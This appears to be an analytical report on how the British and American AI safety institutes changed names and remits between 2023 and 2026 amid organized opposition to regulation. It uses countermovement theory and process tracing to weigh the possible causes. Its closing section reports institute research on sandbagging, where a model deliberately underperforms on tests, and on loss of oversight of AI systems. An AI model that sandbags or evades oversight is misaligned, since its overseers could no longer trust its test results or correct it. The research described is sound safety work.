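# How AI safety institutions changed their names, scope and demands under organized opposition, 2023–2026

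## The institutions, their opponents and the order of events

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models and advises officials on the risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and within a year five other jurisdictions had the same or a similar kind of body. Britain also held the first in a series of international AI safety summits that November. US senators were discussing licences for companies that build frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems of their time.

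By the end of 2026, the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, the theme of the summits had changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact", and the main American state laws required developers to publish safety plans rather than seek permission. Over the same years, investors, some developers and eventually the US government publicly opposed AI safety regulation. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether anyone can verify the safety claims that governments now ask for, lists the renamings and summit themes in order. It argues that each shift "has an independent cause", although all of them moved attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. If so, the fact that the changes went in the same direction is only weak evidence that the opposition caused them.

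### What a safety institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three have technical staff inside government, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no power to regulate. Their core work is running evaluations, which are sets of tasks that show what a model can do and how it behaves. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* describes an April 2024 exercise in which British staff tested public models on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action, and how well their safeguards held. The institutes also do research, help write technical standards and share findings with one another.

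American developers voluntarily submit their models for testing before release, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute. They often provide a version with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what the model itself can do (NIST, 2026). Evaluators from several agencies may take part and give feedback. The company may then improve the product, and it alone decides whether to release it.

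The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its scope was still wide, covering AI's potential to help criminals and weapon makers, bias, manipulation, weak safeguards, and the possibility that people lose control of an advanced system. The paper also put "both AI safety and security" in scope, fifteen months before the word "security" appeared in the institute's name.

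*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) begins its account of why Britain wanted an AI safety institute with ChatGPT, which had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and discussed existential risk. Only the developers were testing frontier models at the time, and Sunak objected to "them marking their own homework". He also declined "to rush to regulate". An institute that could test models but not forbid them suited both positions. It grew out of a taskforce that originally had an industrial purpose. Sunak's government had given the taskforce £100 million to build national capability and spread the use of reliable models, and it turned towards safety in June 2023 under a new head, the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth.

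The British institute's American counterpart followed from President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 (NIST, 2024) and was much smaller. Araujo and colleagues put its funding at $10 million and its staff at about a dozen, while the British AI Security Institute now reports funding of £66 million a year. In August 2024 the US institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The European Union's AI Office does similar testing but also regulates the whole European market.

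Araujo and colleagues think the institutes benefited from having no regulatory powers, because they stayed small and fast and kept out of political fights. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, however, that the British institute has no basis in legislation, that politicians rather than technical staff changed its scope, and that nothing would replace it if it lost their support. Ministers could therefore turn the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in February 2025 without a vote. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) adds that the institute also depends on the cooperation of the companies. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, in autumn 2026, after a presidential order replaced the term "artificial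 intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

### Four kinds of rule

The bills and proposals of these years draw on four kinds of rules. From most to least constraining, they are licensing, liability, mandatory testing or audits, and transparency, though where liability ranks depends heavily on its terms.

Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as universities and think tanks, gave a detailed early account in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). A licence to deploy a model would work like drug approval. A licence to develop one has fewer precedents, but they pointed to American rules on experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens. The case for requiring a development licence is that thieves can steal a model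 before launch, and that a company may use one internally without ever launching it. They thought licensing was right only for the highest-risk activities, and feared that it would burden the developers of 2023 out of proportion to the danger.

Liability leaves a developer free to release a model but makes it pay if harm follows. A fault-based rule requires the victim to show that the developer was careless, while under strict liability it is enough to show that a defect caused the harm. The threat of large claims can deter a developer from releasing a model that no authority would have stopped, but a rule that victims can rarely use hardly constrains anyone. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, which left such claims to national law, but that a revised directive extends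 strict producer liability to software from December 2026.

A law can also require developers to run specified tests, or to let outsiders audit them against a safety standard. The developer needs no permission, but a supervisory authority can demand documents, publish violations and impose fines. Anderljung and colleagues would also let the authority bar the worst offenders from the market. That comes close to licensing, because a power to block a model after a failed test differs from a licence mainly in whether the authority or the developer has to act first.

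Transparency laws require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to have the plans approved. They often protect whistleblowers too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts, recommended this approach under the motto "trust but verify". Even disclosure requirements have legal opponents in the United States, and the report acknowledges that companies may challenge them under the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

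Anderljung and colleagues saw disclosure and licensing as compatible. They wanted disclosure early because a regulator needs information to set and enforce sensible standards. A lawmaker who drops licensing and keeps disclosure may have given up on the larger aim or may be taking the steps in order, and readers cannot tell which from the text of the bill.

### The opposition

In social science, a countermovement is an organized effort against the aims of an existing movement. Here the existing movement was a loose alliance of researchers, nonprofits and officials who wanted rules for advanced AI, and its opponents began by publishing essays.

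*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes effective accelerationism as a current of thought in Silicon Valley that promotes fast, unconstrained technological development as the way to solve global problems. The paper is hostile to this view, objecting to its faith in technology and even more to its faith in markets to steer it. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023 and the best-known text in this spirit, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", that October. The manifesto's list of enemy ideas, reprinted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), included "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Andreessen argued that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so anyone who impedes it commits "a form of murder",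 a phrase highlighted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. His argument works only if rapid development would lead to fewer deaths than delay, which the safety movement disputed.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) suggests that Andreessen did not speak for the whole AI industry. The study coded each sentence of fourteen texts, written by AI executives and investors from 2017 to 2025, for trust in technology as the superior answer to social problems. That trust became more common after ChatGPT's release, but the group also became more polarized, and some members stayed critical. The sample is small, and Pérez-Urbina treats the scores as rough guides.

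In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others backed the super PAC Leading the Future with $100 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates.

By then the opposition also had people in office. According to the Hoover Institution, the Trump administration rescinded safety requirements, sought to preempt (override) state AI laws with a federal rule, and resisted even voluntary oversight. In June 2026 the president signed an order that allows frontier developers to share models with federal evaluators but expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. He had earlier withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership. The Hoover analysis also finds interventionist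 impulses among the administration's senior economic advisers. Unlike an investor, who has to persuade an institution, a president or a cabinet secretary can give it orders, and this difference matters for every case.

Investors and officials both argued that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and pointed to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attacks this argument and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used a version of it in reply to an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree it is safe. The think tank said China would gain an enormous advantage if only America stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tested that logic with a game in which two states each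 choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both race when they are nearly level and value the lead above the danger, but pausing becomes the best choice for each if losing control would be harmful enough. So the China argument holds only under some assumptions, and the real dispute is about how bad a loss of control would be. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

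Opponents of a bill belong to this countermovement when they found an organization to oppose a whole class of rules and pool money across companies to do it, as the backers of the super PAC Leading the Future did. A company that asks for a later deadline or a higher threshold is lobbying in the ordinary way. Individual AI companies are harder to classify. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, the company signed a testing agreement with the US institute in 2024, and its president backed Leading the Future in 2025.

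Researchers who criticized particular rules form a separate group. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) criticized disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It argued that a licensing agency would need agreed tests and eligibility criteria, which could take years to establish, and that the burden might leave the market to a few rich companies. The brief objected to the choice of instrument, and still recommended incident reports and outside audits under government oversight.

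Open-source advocates are on both sides of this line. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall them or supervise later users, so a licence or a broad liability rule could end open release. The programmer Jeremy Howard warned in 2023 that frontier regulation would centralize power, as Ritchie and colleagues record. He had also given feedback on the ideas in *Frontier AI Regulation* and is thanked in its acknowledgements.

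### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman asks a US Senate hearing for an agency that licenses advanced AI |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| June 2023 | Marc Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World" |
| June 2023 | Rishi Sunak announces an international AI Safety Summit |
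| September 2023 | Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley propose a framework with licensing |
| October 2023 | Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce their AI Safety Institutes |
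| February 2024 | Japan founds its AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | Developers make voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit |
| July 2024 | Labour wins the British election with a promise of binding rules for the most powerful models |
| August 2024 | The US institute announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047 |
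| 20 January 2025 | President Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance speaks against excessive AI regulation at the Paris summit |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| June 2025 | California's expert group publishes its final report |
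| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| August 2025 | Investors and AI executives launch Leading the Future |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its statement on superintelligence |
| October 2025 | The European Commission withdraws the AI Liability Directive |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |
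| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in Delhi |
| March 2026 | The White House urges Congress to set a uniform national standard for AI |
| May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2026 | President Trump signs an order on voluntary model testing that rules out mandatory licensing |
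| 29 September 2026 | President Trump orders federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
| December 2026 | Strict producer liability for software is due to begin in the European Union |

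## How to tell accommodation from other causes

Vice President Vance spoke against AI regulation in Paris on 11 February 2025, and Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name three days later. The British government could have been giving way to pressure, but the dates are also consistent with several other explanations. Telling them apart requires knowing how institutions usually behave when opponents organize against them, and what evidence the other possible causes would have left.

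### How opponents change each other

The standard account of countermovements is "Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity" (1996), by the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg. In its definition, quoted in Brulle and Aronczyk's chapter on opposition to climate policy, *Environmental Countermovements* (2019), the two sides "share many of the same objects of concern" and compete for the attention of the state, the media and the public. Meyer and Staggenborg expect a countermovement to form when a movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies. AI safety met the first two conditions by the end of 2023, when governments were founding institutes and senators were discussing licences. The opponents' most powerful allies took office in January 2025.

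"Political opportunity" means the features of a political setting that affect a campaign's chance of success, such as a sympathetic minister or a friendly court. Meyer and Staggenborg's main point is that each side is part of the other's political opportunity, so a victory for one can help the other to mobilize. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (Staggenborg, 2024) shows this with fifty years of history. After the Supreme Court legalized abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, opponents of abortion became the more energetic side. They failed to get a constitutional amendment through Congress, then turned to state legislatures, courts and street protests, where abortion rights groups had to follow them. After the Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, abortion rights supporters had the stronger reason to mobilize.

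A movement with an organized opponent also has to adjust its methods, and sometimes its words. *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (Derichs and Fennert, 2014) collects cases from North Africa and Southeast Asia. In Morocco, feminist and Islamist groups seem to have agreed to pursue gender "equity" instead of "equality". Opponents of equality in these debates often use "equity" to mean complementary roles for men and women, so changing that one word conceded a good deal of substance. In the United States, by contrast, the National Association for Repeal of Abortion Laws became the National Abortion Rights Action League after *Roe* because its old name was out of date. The Court had just struck down the laws that the group wanted repealed.

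Participants' accounts of who won are poor evidence. In 1992 the Supreme Court upheld *Roe* but allowed more restrictions on abortion. Staggenborg writes that both sides "eagerly declared themselves the losers", since a threat brings in supporters. AI safety advocates who call a new name a surrender, and opponents who call it a victory, have similar reasons to exaggerate.

A harder problem is that both sides react to the same events. *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics* (Meyer and Staggenborg, 2008) studied events that the *New York Times* covered from 1959 to 1996. It found that political opportunities and opponents' actions both affected each movement's strategy, and that the opponents were responding to the same opportunities. An election can embolden an institute's critics and also bring in a new minister to oversee it. The institute's name may then change soon after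 its critics become more vocal, even if nobody in government listened to them.

Opposing movements also differ in staying power. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grew during policy fights, but the side with steadier revenue kept growing for longer. Gun rights groups depended much less on dramatic events to keep people's attention. A rich opponent can also apply pressure in quiet months, so an institution may give way when nothing in the news explains it.

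### Changing the words and changing the work

Sociologists call the schemas through which people interpret events "frames", and people fight over them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) identifies three main framing debates about AI, one of which is whether to slow it down or speed it up. The paper draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals and millions of newspaper articles and social media posts.

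David Snow and three colleagues described how movements fit their frames to an audience in "Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation" (1986). They distinguished four processes, which are easy to transfer to an AI safety institute:

- *Bridging* connects a group with people who already share its view but have had no contact with it. An institute might take its results on dangerous capabilities to intelligence agencies that already worry about new weapons.
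- *Amplification* stresses something already in the frame. An institute that covers both safety and security talks mostly about security.
- *Extension* adds concerns that were marginal to the group but matter to the people it wants to attract. An institute adds fraud, or economic growth, to its list of purposes.
- *Transformation* replaces the old meaning. "AI risk" stops meaning harm to the public and comes to mean losing a race against China.

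Bridging and amplification can leave the original work unchanged. Extension takes staff time away from it unless the budget grows, and transformation tends to end it. The kind of reframing therefore partly indicates how much an institution has given up, but only its budget and publications can confirm this.

Snow and colleagues drew their examples from a Buddhist movement, Hare Krishna, the peace movement and neighbourhood groups, all of which needed recruits. A safety institute needs ministers' approval and AI companies' cooperation. The four categories still describe an institute's language reasonably well, but they don't explain why it chose that language. An institute that amplifies "security" may be trying to avoid criticism, or it may have found serious security problems.

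Christine Oliver's "Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes" (1991) is more relevant because it concerns established organizations under outside pressure. It distinguishes five responses, each with three typical tactics. The last column shows what each response could look like at an institute whose critics object to the word "safety".

| Response | Oliver's tactics | What the institute does |
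|---|---|---|
| Acquiesce | Habit, imitation, compliance | Takes a new name and ends the work that the critics dislike |
| Compromise | Balancing, pacifying, bargaining | Takes a new name, gives up one field and keeps the others |
| Avoid | Concealing, buffering, escaping | Takes a new name and continues the same work |
| Defy | Dismissing, challenging, attacking | Keeps the name and ignores or disputes the criticism |
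| Manipulate | Co-opting, influencing, controlling | Recruits critics as advisers, or campaigns to change what they want |

The institute takes a new name in three of the five rows, and the name alone cannot show which of the three occurred.

Oliver also predicted when organizations resist pressure. They should resist less when they depend heavily on whoever applies it, or when the law backs the demand. They should resist more when the demand conflicts with their goals, or when different groups want incompatible things from them. On Oliver's account, the British institute should rarely resist ministers, however much its staff disagree, because it depends on them for its existence.

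All three theories also fit badly here. Simin Fadaee, in a chapter of Derichs and Fennert's collection, describes social movements as more organized than crowds and less organized than bureaucracies, with participants who can easily join and leave. A government institute is a bureaucracy, and civil servants carry out ministers' decisions. When a minister orders a new name, the institute has nothing to decide, so "acquiesce" is a misleading label for what it does. Goldstone's (2004) account fits government bodies better because it places movements in a field alongside state actors, allies, countermovements and the public.

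Even then, somebody made a choice. The minister may have wanted to calm investors or a foreign government, in which case the government was accommodating them and the institute was following orders. The institute's managers may also have had some say in how much of the old work continued under the new name. Anyone asking whether the change was an accommodation therefore first needs to establish whose choice they are judging.

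### Seven explanations

Accommodation has at least six rivals, and each should leave its own kind of evidence.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | Those who decide discuss their critics beforehand; words change more than work; similar bodies without critics keep their names | The decision predates the opposition |
| Imposed change after an election | The order comes early in a new government, along with other reversals of its predecessor's policy | The same government held office throughout, or the plan is older than the election |
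| Diplomacy between allies | The change accompanies talks with a government that dislikes the old wording | Officials settled on it before the ally took that position |
| Growth policy | Economic ministries lead, and investment plans or deals with companies arrive at the same time | Economic ministries had no part in it |
| Expert advice | A report recommends the change first, and the new text follows the report | Officials commissioned the report after they had decided |
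| New evidence about risks | Work moves towards dangers that recent tests or incidents have made more pressing | Work moves away from dangers that the same tests show growing |
| Correction of a name that was too broad | Remit and budget stay the same, and the new name describes what staff already did | Subjects leave the remit along with the word |

Several of these causes can operate together. A government that wants growth may also want to please an ally, and new evidence may give ministers a good reason to do what they already wanted.

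Accommodation and growth policy are especially hard to separate. A minister who believes that regulation holds back the economy will do what the opponents of regulation want without any pressure from them. The resulting policy is the same as under accommodation, but the cause is agreement. The opponents may also have persuaded the minister to hold that belief, which makes the two causes even harder to tell apart.

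Accommodation is also difficult to distinguish from correcting a name that was too broad, because an institution trying to placate its critics would probably say publicly that it was only making its name more precise. The institution's remit is therefore better evidence of why the name changed than its press release.

An imposed change can still be a success for the countermovement. Brulle and Aronczyk give the example of the Sagebrush Rebellion, a protest by ranchers, miners and other western interests against federal limits on land use. In 1981 President Reagan made one of its leaders, James Watt, Secretary of the Interior, which put him in charge of federal land. If Watt's department weakened a rule, its staff were following orders from a leader of the rebellion, not accommodating it. Evidence that a government imposed a change rules out accommodation by the institute, but the opposition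 may still have influenced that government.

### What a cause leaves behind

Political scientists use process tracing to study causes in single cases. They look for evidence of the steps that would connect a supposed cause to its effect, rather than comparing many cases statistically. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) named the method's main tests.

A hoop test concerns evidence that a cause must leave if it operated. If the evidence is missing, the explanation is probably wrong, but finding it proves little, because other causes may leave it too. For example, a suspect must have been in town on the day of the crime, but so were thousands of other people. A smoking-gun test concerns evidence that is hard to explain in any other way. Finding it nearly proves the explanation, while failing to find it barely weakens the explanation, because most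 causes leave no such evidence. Van Evera called evidence that is weak in both directions a "straw in the wind", and timing is usually evidence of this kind.

Probability makes the difference exact. For any explanation,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

This ratio is close to zero when a hypothesis fails a hoop test and very large when a smoking gun turns up. Evidence that is about equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true has a ratio near one and should hardly change anyone's mind.

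### An invented renaming

Suppose a country has an Office for Drone Safety. A new government takes power in January. In March a famous investor gives a speech attacking the office as an enemy of progress, and within a month the office is renamed the Office for Drone Standards. This example and the percentages below are invented.

| Explanation | Probability before looking at the timing | Chance that the renaming comes within a month of such a speech | Probability afterwards |
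|---|---|---|---|
| The office's leaders chose the name to calm critics | 30% | 60% | 38% |
| The new government ordered it | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Something else | 30% | 30% | 19% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. For accommodation, that is 0.18 divided by 0.47. The suspicious timing has raised the probability of accommodation by only eight points, and a government order is still the most likely explanation.

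The chance in the second row is high because the election led to both the speech and the order. Investors speak up when they expect to be heard, and new governments tend to rename institutions. The chance in the third row is 30 per cent because people often attack the office, so a renaming on a random date would quite often come soon after an attack.

If such speeches were rare, the third row would change. With one speech in two years, a renaming for an unrelated reason would fall in the month after it only about 4 per cent of the time. The probability of accommodation would rise to 46 per cent and that of a government order to 51 per cent. Coincidence would be very unlikely, but the timing would still not distinguish accommodation from a government order.

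Better evidence would separate the causes more clearly. Suppose the office's leaders first heard the new name when the minister announced it. This is a hoop test, since leaders who chose the name must have known about it. Suppose also that the chance of their not knowing is 2 per cent if they chose the name, 60 per cent if the government ordered it and 30 per cent otherwise. The probability of accommodation then falls from 38 per cent, in the last column of the table, to 2 per cent, and the probability of a government order rises to 80 per cent.

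Suppose instead that researchers find a memo in which the director proposes the new name "so that they leave our budget alone". Officials seldom write such things down, and the public seldom sees them when they do, so the chance of finding one is perhaps 20 per cent even if the director had that motive. Without the motive, it might be 1 per cent. Finding the memo would raise the probability of accommodation from 38 per cent to 93 per cent. Searching and finding no memo would lower it only to 33 per cent.

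The date an institution began preparing a change can rule out a particular event as the cause without ruling out earlier opposition. If it contracted for new signs in December, a speech the following March could not have caused the name change, but critics may already have been complaining for a year.

### Independent causes with a common direction

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a position paper, attributes each renaming to an independent cause but does not name those causes where it makes the claim, so their independence has to be checked case by case.

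Separate causes can produce shifts in the same direction, and the common direction of the four shifts on the paper's list, two renamed institutes and two changes of summit theme, is less remarkable than it looks. Both institutes and the summit series had "safety" in their names in November 2023, so any change to that word could only remove it. The chance of all four shifts moving away from safety would be one in sixteen only if each had been equally likely to move towards it. It is also debatable whether "impact" is any further from safety than "action".

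The Paris summit, the British renaming and the American one all fell between February and June 2025, which is harder to put down to chance. The timing suggests a shared influence, most obviously the change of government in Washington. The date of preparations is again a hoop test for that explanation. If France settled on its theme before the American election of November 2024, the election result cannot explain the theme.

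"Independent" could mean that different people took each decision for their own immediate reasons, which is quite possible even if they all worried about falling behind in AI. It could also have the statistical meaning, that learning of one change should not alter anyone's estimate of the next. This second claim is much stronger and is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Seth and Sankarapu describe three uncoordinated pressures that favour quick and simple checks on AI models: the rush to release products, competition between nations, and the convenience of tests that are easy to run. If competition between nations influenced the decisions in London, Paris and Washington, those decisions had a common cause. Seth and Sankarapu also suspect a feedback loop, in which governments accept weak evidence of safety and later rules copy the low standard, though they say they have inferred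 the loop and not proved it. The first meaning is therefore more plausible, and it is compatible with the opposition having influenced some or all of the decisions.

Seth and Sankarapu also report that outside testing of AI models grew over the same years, and that the British institute was among the testers. A government can thus drop the word "safety" while one of its bodies does more safety work.

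### Five questions for every case

1. Who decided? The answer separates a choice by the institution from an order. If a minister gave the order, the question of accommodation moves to the minister, and so does the search for evidence.

2. When was it planned? The announcement is usually the least informative date. Drafts, contracts, consultations and budget papers show whether a plan existed before the election, speech or report that supposedly caused it.

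3. What changed besides the words? Powers, money, staff and subjects of research show whether a reframing was also a retreat. A narrower name with the same remit supports the idea of a correction. If the remit shrinks as well, that explanation fails, and it becomes important which subjects disappeared and who had objected to them.

4. What reasons did people give in public and in private? Public reasons are weak evidence, because nearly every explanation predicts a press release about focus and clarity. Internal messages, later testimony and remarks against the speaker's own interest are worth more. They are also rare, so their absence should lower the probability of accommodation only slightly.

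5. What happened where the pressure was absent? If similar institutions without organized critics made the same change, the critics probably did not cause it. Institutions that met the same critics and changed nothing are equally useful, and some institutes did keep "safety" in their names. The comparison needs care, because a country without a strong opposition may also have had no change of government, no summit to host and no American ally to please.

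## Britain: from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The British institute had four names in under two years. Rishi Sunak's government launched it in spring 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, turned it towards safety that June, and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November it became the AI Safety Institute. Its mandate, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept that name for seven months. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute.

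"Safety" was therefore in the name for only fifteen months, and ministers added it because they had changed their minds about the taskforce's purpose. The next name change could have had a similar cause, so it is not by itself evidence of outside pressure.

### The remit before and after

Kyle made his announcement at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after the Paris summit. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. The institute would "not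 focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said that its work "won't change".

The institute's original remit was wider. Meyer (2025) writes in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that Sunak's government had asked the institute to study how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when transport and emergency services use it. The institute had also invited grant applications on those subjects.

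| Subject | Founding remit, 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included, with closer ties to defence and intelligence bodies |
| Crime | Included | Expanded, with a new team |
| Loss of human control over AI | Included | Missing from the press release's examples, but Kyle confirmed it ten days later |
| Manipulation and misinformation | Included | Not named, though the government ruled out a focus on "freedom of speech" |
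| Bias | Included | Excluded |

Politico, quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, compared the institute's website before and after the announcement and found smaller changes in the same direction. "Societal impacts", formerly a reason for evaluating models, had become "societal resilience". The site no longer mentioned "unequal outcomes" or AI "harming individual welfare", and it had replaced "public accountability" with keeping the public "safe and secure". The old wording covered harms that an ordinary, lawful use of AI might do to a person, such as an unfair loan decision, while the new wording fits attacks and emergencies better.

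On 24 February Kyle explained the change in a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit, and the priorities they have always focussed ...". His department dealt with bias through other work. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge supports developing remedies for discrimination by AI systems, and it also works on AI assurance, which means methods of checking that organizations adopt AI responsibly.

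### The dispute over "security"

Critics had two worries about the new remit, one of which was bias in AI systems. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent AI research body in London, told Meyer that such bias was already causing "concrete harm and discriminatory outcomes". The government had promised to tackle these harms through the AI Safety Institute, and he could not see who would do it now. Kyle's answer about the Fairness Innovation Challenge came ten days later and only partly addresses this concern. The institute's special advantage is that developers let it examine models before release, and neither of the programmes Kyle named, as he described them, involves such testing.

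Responding to the renaming, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that frontier models endanger national security when armed forces use them, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and the models may leak sensitive training data (Khlaaf, 2025). She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear such systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The press release announcing the renaming gave her some cause for concern, since it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A separate government unit had negotiated the agreement, but Kyle was now promoting a partnership with a company whose models his institute was supposed to test impartially.

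Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, took the opposite view, calling the change "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks". In its account, campaigners and officials had pushed hard in 2023 to include bias and ethics in AI safety. This had made catastrophic risks harder to act on, because Republicans who disliked one part of the agenda would reject all of it. It argued that dropping the work on bias would protect the rest of the agenda.

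This defence works only if "security" includes dangers that nobody intends. A security problem usually involves an attacker, such as a criminal or a hostile state, but a model could escape its developer's control without one. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* accepted the British name on condition that the work covered both misuse and unintended dangers. It argued that looking only at misuse was like worrying about an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane.

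On the day of the announcement, Meyer thought the institute had already failed this test because it no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok". But the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems", meaning systems with roughly human abilities in all areas. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) also cited that year's International AI Safety Report, with computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as lead author, on the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves". He said the country must not ignore these risks.

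### What the institute did next

The institute's later work mostly supports Hogarth and Kyle. In December 2025, ten months after the name change, the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) listed the main areas of two years of testing as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and human influence. The institute's tests in April 2024, before the name change, also covered the first four. Bias is on neither list, so the subject the government removed from the institute's remit had not been among its main tests.

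The AI Security Institute itself also kept using the word "safety". The cover of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) has the words "Safety", "Security" and "Opportunity". In the introduction, the institute describes itself as "dedicated to AI safety and security research" and says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems.

Work on loss of control grew more prominent. In December 2025, the institute's Model Transparency team published a study of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. According to the AI Security Institute, the study used an auditing game to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging. Sandbagging could undermine the institute's other results, because a model that hides its abilities would make tests for dangerous capabilities unreliable.

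The same team and another, called Situational Awareness, then asked whether people would remain able to supervise AI systems at all. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts and covers three tasks: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating after something has gone wrong. According to the AI Security Institute's introduction to the study, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems*, the question is becoming urgent because models now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so how far anyone can trust them depends on the quality of the oversight. The problems studied in all this research could arise without a criminal or a foreign enemy, and a purely security-minded agency would probably not give them so much attention.

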